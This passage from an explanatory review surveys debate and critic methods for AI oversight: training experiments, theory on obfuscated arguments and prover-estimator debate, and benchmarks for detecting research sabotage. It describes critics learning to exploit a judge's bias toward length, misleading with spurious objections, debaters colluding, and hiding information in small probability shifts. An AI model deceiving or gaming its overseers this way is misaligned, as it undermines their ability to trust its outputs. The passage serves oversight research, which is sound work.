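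The researchers also trained a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent. After training, the judge sided with the consultant 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate. Since the consultant argued for the right answer half the time, it gained about as much support for wrong answers as for right ones. If the judge's accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, its acceptance of right answers rose from 54% to 68% and its acceptance of wrong ones nearly doubled, from 18% to 32%, so the reward gap between right and wrong answers stayed at 0.36.

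Training also changed how the models argued. The debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer and mostly repeated itself in its second speech. The skills the debater learned worked almost equally well on GPT-4o, which was not the judge used in training. The consultant's worked less reliably on GPT-4o, which suggests it had learned the quirks of its training judge.

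But the debaters may not have learned to refute each other. When the judge read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Most of the advantage came from hearing both sides. One-turn debates, which left no chance to reply, were just as good as two-turn debates. Irving and colleagues had expected lying to be a losing strategy because the opponent could refute it, but this experiment provides little evidence for that.

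#### A critic during mathematics training

The 2026 DeepMind study tested whether debate could stop the reward hacking in its baseline. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticized it, and the same weak judge voted eight times on which side was right. Each copy's score was its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the solution, its writer scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both copies were trained on these scores.

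With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed much more closely tied to the truth, and the model's accuracy remained near its peak. That peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may keep training well past that point.

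Debate didn't prevent reward hacking by itself. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. They think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge by default, unless developers add restrictions like this one.

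In a concurrent study, Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved a model's mathematics but also taught its critic to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the worse result partly to easier problems, nearly all of which the model could solve before training. Both studies indicate that a critic trained to win may learn to mislead. Carro and colleagues mention that a jury of different judges might reduce this risk. The transfer results from the Llama experiment partly support this idea, since an argument that exploits one judge's quirks may fail on another.

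A critic's usefulness also depends on which errors it prevents. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, adding a critic lowered false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejection about the same. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge became less likely to check the answer after reading the criticism.

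That study involved no training. It shows that a critic can give the judge a better signal to start with, but only the training experiments test whether the signal lasts.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Most debate experiments report how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should instead measure how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Let p(right) be the judge's confidence in the right answer after a model argues for it, and p(wrong) the judge's confidence in the wrong answer after the model argues for that. They define

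agent score difference = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. These are also the first judge's acceptance rates in the worked example, and the measure is closely related to the reward gap. In their experiments, the researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values. The formula they give for this then simplifies to

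2 · (p(right) − p(wrong))

which is twice the reward gap, with the judge's confidence in place of a yes or no.

The score difference can diverge from the judge's accuracy, as it would for the earlier judge who approved every answer. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. If a judge always believed the model, the judge would be more than 90% accurate, but the score difference would be zero.

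Accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant argues for the truth. The same judge can have different accuracies depending on whether researchers fix that share at half or let the consultant choose a side. The score difference avoids this problem because it considers arguments for the true answer and arguments for the false one separately. Accuracy and the score difference agree in a debate where identical debaters speak at the same time, because the judge reads the same arguments whichever debater is telling the truth.

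Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as debaters and consultants. The reward gaps in the last column of the table are half their scores.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Equivalent reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
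| Consultancy with questions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

The figures for the judge alone show the reward a model would get by giving whichever answer the judge already believed. The incentive was no better when the judge read one argument, the setup closest to RLHF. It was much worse when the judge could question a consultant, apparently because the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. Debate gave the best incentive, but it was only modestly better than the judge alone, and the experiment had only one judge and easy problems.

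Another limitation is that the measure averages over wrong answers the researchers told a model to argue for, whereas training favors whichever wrong answers earn the most reward. In the worked example, the average wrong answer earns 0.6, so telling the truth seems to earn 0.2 more. But a polished error earns 0.9, which is 0.1 more than a right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should look at the worst case as well as the average. One way to search for the worst case is to train a sneaky prover, which is rewarded for finding the wrong answers that the judge is most likely to accept.

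## Does help for the judge keep up as models pull ahead?

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime sceptic about AI alignment, debated Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of judged debate, at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns to state a belief, while the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, is probably out of reach for today's institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026).

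### Why sceptics expect the help to fail

Yudkowsky had given his reasons in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). Human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns from their verdicts learns the errors too. When a system is much smarter than its supervisors, they can't work out what its plans would lead to, even if they can read every line. Setting AI systems against each other stops working once they are capable enough to coordinate.

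Some of the developers of scalable oversight also doubt it will be enough. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves as AI progress accelerates.

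Relying on older AI systems to help people check newer ones raises what Krueger calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. If people trust a new system because an older one helped them check it, they first need a reason to trust the older one. Krueger compares this to a proof by induction that lacks its first case. Even if the first assistant is trustworthy, errors could build up. If each system had a 95% chance of passing its trustworthiness on to the next, a chain of ten handovers would succeed only about 60% of the time.

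Debate is a partial answer because it doesn't assume that either assistant is safe. Each debater only has to want to win and be able to expose the other's lies. Collusion is also harder than it sounds. Two debaters who agreed to lie would each win half the time on average, the same as if both were honest, but either could be certain of winning the current debate by exposing the other, and training would reward that. The agreement would hold only if the models cared about something more than their reward, which is what Yudkowsky fears, or if training never led either of them to try betrayal.

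*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Irving and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. To make the safety case, the developer would have to show that training made the agent good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that the company can tolerate the occasional error. Elasky and colleagues note that the argument also depends on assumptions about how training explores and where it ends up. The safety case answers the charge of circularity by starting from a judge who can settle small questions instead of from a safe assistant. It then depends mostly on the second claim, that winning requires honesty.

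### Settling a long dispute by checking one step

The theory of debate explains how a judge who can check only a small part of a dispute might still settle it. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. The judge can check any one step but doesn't have time to check them all.

The debaters agree on the starting values and disagree on the result, so the judge asks both for the values at the halfway point. If they give the same values, the disagreement arises in the second half. If they give different values, it already exists by the midpoint, and the judge can ignore the second half. Each question halves the part in dispute. After 20 questions, the debaters agree on the values before one particular step and disagree on the values after it. The judge carries out that step and sees who is wrong, so a debater who always gives the true values can't lose.

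Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one question. With 300 questions, the judge could settle a dispute about a calculation with more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a general version of this in 2018. They modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If one system argues unopposed, such a judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a right answer has a proof short enough to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

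The theorem sets no limit on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. But it assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the last step, that the question breaks down into steps with definite answers, and that the debaters play perfectly, which training may not produce. In the example, the honest debater has to know the true values at any point the judge asks about, and for the longest calculations no computer could ever work them out.

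Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dealt with this last problem in 2023. In their "doubly-efficient" debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

They also allowed for steps that depend on human judgment, such as whether a paragraph is misleading. People may answer such questions differently from one day to the next, so the first debater states the probability of a "yes". The second debater can accept the figure or stop the debate to dispute it. In a dispute, the judge collects many independent answers to that one question and compares their average with the stated probability.

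*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the constants for this protocol, and they show that it is far from practical use. Let K measure how strongly errors in individual judgments affect the final answer. When K is 1, the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in the stated probability, which by the paper's formula requires more than 19 million answers to the disputed question. When K is 2, it requires four times as many. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so a real version might need far fewer answers. The number also doesn't grow with the length of the computation, as long as K stays the same. But the answers must be independent, and one person's repeated answers aren't, because the person remembers the earlier ones.

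### Flaws that neither side can find

Doubly-efficient debate still assumes that the honest debater knows which step is wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano ran experiments in which people debated physics problems, and in 2020 they described a case where this assumption fails, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can present a long argument in which every step looks plausible and at least one is false, without knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to identify the mistake.

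For example, a fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors, which can be impractically hard to find. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which to attack. If the guess is right, the dishonest debater splits that half in two and the honest debater has to guess again. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the chance of ten right guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024.

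In this case, the honest debater could show the judge the fast test. On other questions, the debater may have good reason to think that an argument is wrong but no short way to prove it. The judge then sees a long argument that nobody has refuted and cannot tell it from a sound one.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find a flaw. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues in the same way on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

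Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the whole argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being sound, so the judge isn't convinced. The prover can dispute one of the probabilities, but it gains nothing on average because a step picked at random is true 99 times out of 100. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw from the estimator if it can't find the flaw itself.

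The researchers prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as the opponent uses if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. The argument with 100 steps isn't stable, and this would be a problem even if every step were true. An estimator who gave each step 99% would be only one percentage point too low on each, so the prover would gain little from disputing any of them, and the judge would still give the conclusion a probability of 37%.

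A conclusion is much safer when it has five independent lines of support and needs only three of them. If each line has a 99% chance of holding up, the conclusion has a 99.999% chance. Many scientific findings rest on evidence of this kind. One false step can ruin a mathematical proof, but a proof checker can verify proofs written in a formal language. The hardest cases for both methods are long informal arguments in which every step matters, such as an argument that a new AI system is safe because a dozen separate safeguards all work.

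The proof compares the two debaters with each other. It doesn't cover debates in which one debater is much more capable than the other, and it still needs a person to judge the last small claim correctly.

### Judges who make mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, drops the assumption that the judge makes no mistakes. In its setup, an AI system argues for an answer with no opponent. A person checks details of the answer, accepts it after enough checks pass, and rejects it as soon as one fails. The paper proves limits on the risk of accepting a wrong answer and the risk of rejecting a right one, and these limits hold however capable the AI system is.

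In the simplest case, let s be the highest chance that a single check passes a wrong answer, and c the chance that a right answer passes it, which requires the AI system to respond adequately and the person to make no mistake. After n checks,

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ sⁿ

share of right answers accepted ≥ cⁿ

One of the paper's examples is multiplying two matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A randomized test called Freivalds' check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If the person makes a mistake on one check in 100, s is at most 0.51 and c is 0.99. The last column shows the smallest reward gap that these limits allow.

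| Checks | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products accepted, at least | Reward gap, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 99% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 97.0% | 0.84 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 94.1% | 0.92 |
| 20 | less than 0.001% | 81.8% | 0.82 |

Six checks would be best for training. More checks would reject nearly all the remaining wrong products, but the person's mistakes would also reject more and more right ones. A tired or less skilled judge would do worse, and one who made a mistake on one check in ten would accept as few as 53% of the right products with six checks.

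The result depends on having a check that is likely to expose a wrong answer. The paper also considers a conference organizer who checks a schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule has 200 requirements and breaks one, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict. Even an organizer who makes no mistakes would need 598 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 200 in order would be better. For a question like whether a research plan is sound, nobody knows the chance that a given check would expose a mistake, so the formulas can't be applied.

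People may also be bad at judging steps in isolation. The paper cites 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This disagreement is a problem for the theory of debate, which requires a person to judge the last step correctly.

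The paper's tests used a second language model in place of the person, on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers this verifier accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest.

### True statements with a hidden purpose

A debater may plant other beliefs in a judge who still reaches the right verdict. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge is safe, and it is. The system arguing that it is safe has twenty true arguments to choose from. It could steer the city away from a certain contractor by picking the five that mention the contractor's past mistakes. The contractor then loses the next job, even though the judge was right about the bridge and no one lied.

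Holland and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in September 2026, study this freedom in the doubly-efficient protocol. The judge can't detect very small errors in a stated probability, so a debater can shift its figures slightly up or down to convey something unrelated to the question. The shifts don't affect who wins. The information they carry grows with the square of their size and in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate can convey a lot through shifts individually too small to notice.

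This result is about the information in a transcript. The researchers did not test whether a judge's beliefs would change, and most readers would never notice a pattern in the third decimal place. The bridge example is closer to the practical worry, but the theorem doesn't cover it directly. The paper is more convincing in its general point that a guarantee about the verdict doesn't extend to everything else the judge learns. More computation can also widen the range of shifts that escape detection.

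The researchers suggest having the opponent look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This limits the strategy they studied but gives the judge more work. It doesn't prevent a debater from choosing among true arguments.

### Experiments with weaker AI judges

The theorems leave open whether real judges can use the help they get. Researchers often test this by having a weaker language model judge stronger ones, which lets them vary the capability gap.

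Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of this kind at Google DeepMind in 2024, with nine tasks that included reading comprehension, mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate clearly outperformed the unaided judge only on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, and results on the others were mixed. Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in previous studies.

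They also let the AI system choose which answer to defend. When there is no opponent, this is called open consultancy. It is closer to how people use chatbots, and it is a harder baseline to beat because a strong model usually chooses the right answer. When the model chose a wrong answer, which is when oversight matters most, it convinced the judge less often in debate than in consultancy. But all of these models are now old, and the study doesn't show what happens with today's models.

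#### When the honest side is the weaker one

In 2025, Engels and colleagues directly measured the effect of a capability gap. In their version of debate, a weaker model argued to a judge for the right answer, and a stronger model argued for a wrong one. They expressed general capability as an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11.

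A debater arguing for the truth persuaded the judge 51.7% of the time against an opponent rated 400 Elo points higher. By the Elo formula, arguing for the truth gave an advantage of slightly more than 400 points. Supporters of debate can take this as evidence that lying is a handicap.

It would be nearly useless as a training signal, though. If the judge accepts the right answer 51.7% of the time and the wrong one 48.3% of the time, the reward gap is only about 0.03. By Rad and colleagues' rule, training would take roughly 29 times as long as with a perfect judge. The success rate fell further when the stronger model was more capable. Developers can avoid this problem by having a model debate a copy of itself, as Irving and colleagues intended, but the copies may share the same misconceptions.

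#### A critic the judge can use

The May 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues is the most detailed test so far of when a critic helps. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, a critic free to agree or disagree gave its opinion, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic reduced false acceptance in three of five pairings compared with the baseline, open consultancy, which used the same answer but no critic.

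They scored judges by macro-F1, which first calculates a score for each kind of answer. For wrong answers, it is

F1 = 2 · (wrong answers rejected) / (all wrong answers + all answers rejected)

The score for right answers uses acceptances in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge who approves all of the first model's 1,000 answers in the original example is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41. The first judge in that example is 68% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.60, so macro-F1 is a better guide than accuracy to which judge is more useful.

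The table lists the five pairings by the difference between the two models' solve rates (the share of problems each could solve alone). The last column shows how often judges with correct verdicts had worked through the problem themselves instead of repeating what the other models said.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solve rates alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked: without critic → with critic |
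|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |

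The size of the capability gap doesn't explain these results. The first two pairings have almost the same gap, yet only one benefited. Debate also helped in the two pairings with the largest gaps, but both involved logic puzzles, so the task may have made the difference. The first pairing has two figures because the result depended on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions improved the judge's score without a critic, and the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

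Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three pairings where the critic helped, and neither held in the other two.

Every strong model was better at recognizing right answers than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of problems but checking answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. That wasn't enough to make a model useful as a critic, because a critic that checks well adds nothing if the judge already checks just as well.

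Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A measure unrelated to the outcome would rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten by chance, and the researchers looked at several measures before settling on this one. They describe it as a hypothesis. They also note that the logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from other differences in capability. The figures for how often judges checked come from a sample of transcripts on the programming problems.

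#### One objection was enough

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference, and in the pairings that benefited, judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Extra computation didn't explain the gain, at least on the programming problems. Replacing the critic with a second consultant, who also wrote an answer and argued for it, didn't help judges as much.

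This is good news for developers, because one critique takes far fewer resources than a debate, but it is less encouraging for the theory. The complexity results depend on a long exchange that narrows a dispute to a single step, and these judges didn't need a long exchange. Either the problems were short enough for a judge to check the first objection directly, or the models didn't use the later rounds to narrow the dispute. The experiment therefore can't show whether narrowing works when it is needed. Elasky and colleagues also point out that later rounds may still be valuable during training, which they did not test.

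In the three pairings that benefited, the judge with a critic ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. Using the critic's opinion as the verdict would have given about the same accuracy without a judge. The judge would be useful if it could catch a critic that lied, but these critics had no reason to lie. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from an honest assistant, but not that it can do without an honest one, so Krueger's objection remains open.

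#### Looking for sabotage

Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, tried debate on a task closer to the one in Irving's safety case. They used Auditing Sabotage Bench, a benchmark containing the code of nine AI safety papers in original and subtly sabotaged versions, which people find hard to tell apart. They found that debate gave an AI judge little or no benefit over working alone.

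They had more success with groups of AI agents that each looked for one specific kind of sabotage. They measured success by how often a sabotaged version would be rated more suspicious than an original, where guessing would give 50%. The groups did about nine percentage points better than a single judge, though the difference was within the noise. The work is unfinished, so it doesn't show that debate can't find sabotage. The debaters may have been no better than the judge at spotting it, in which case Elasky and colleagues' hypothesis would predict no benefit from debate.

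### What a wider gap changes

When a model becomes more capable, a critic built from it does too, but the human judge does not. Suppose a critic can explain 60% of the flaws in a model's answers, and the judge can confirm 80% of those explanations. With the critic's help, the judge then rejects 48% of the wrong answers. If a stronger critic can explain 90% of the flaws, but its explanations are harder to follow and the judge can confirm only half of them, that figure drops to 45%. The critic's help keeps up only if explaining more flaws makes up for the judge confirming a smaller share of the explanations.

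*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* found that larger models were better critics, although their own answers were also harder to criticize. There is less evidence about judges. Two small judges, Qwen3-4B and the Gemma model in Carro and colleagues' study, didn't benefit from help. gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems alone, but it also failed because it stopped checking. Better instructions or training may correct that, but they wouldn't help a judge who can't follow the explanation at all.

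In theory, the gap between the debaters and the judge can grow without limit as long as every dispute ends in a step the judge can check. The experiments give this some support: Gemini 3 Flash benefited from a critic when judging logic puzzles, even though it could solve only one in eight. But the judge could check the last step in these puzzles, because a proposed solution is easy to compare with the examples. Sceptics expect judges to lose this ability when models reason with concepts that people don't have. No experiment described here tests that situation, and people can't judge superhuman answers in their field until such answers exist.

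Mathematics may soon provide such a test, now that AI systems are proving results that experts had failed to prove. A proof checker could determine whether a proof is correct while people judge an informal version of it with a critic's help. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit before using debate as a training signal, to test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A developer could repeat the audit with each new model to see whether the benefit shrinks. For questions without known answers, the developer would have to assume that the result still holds.
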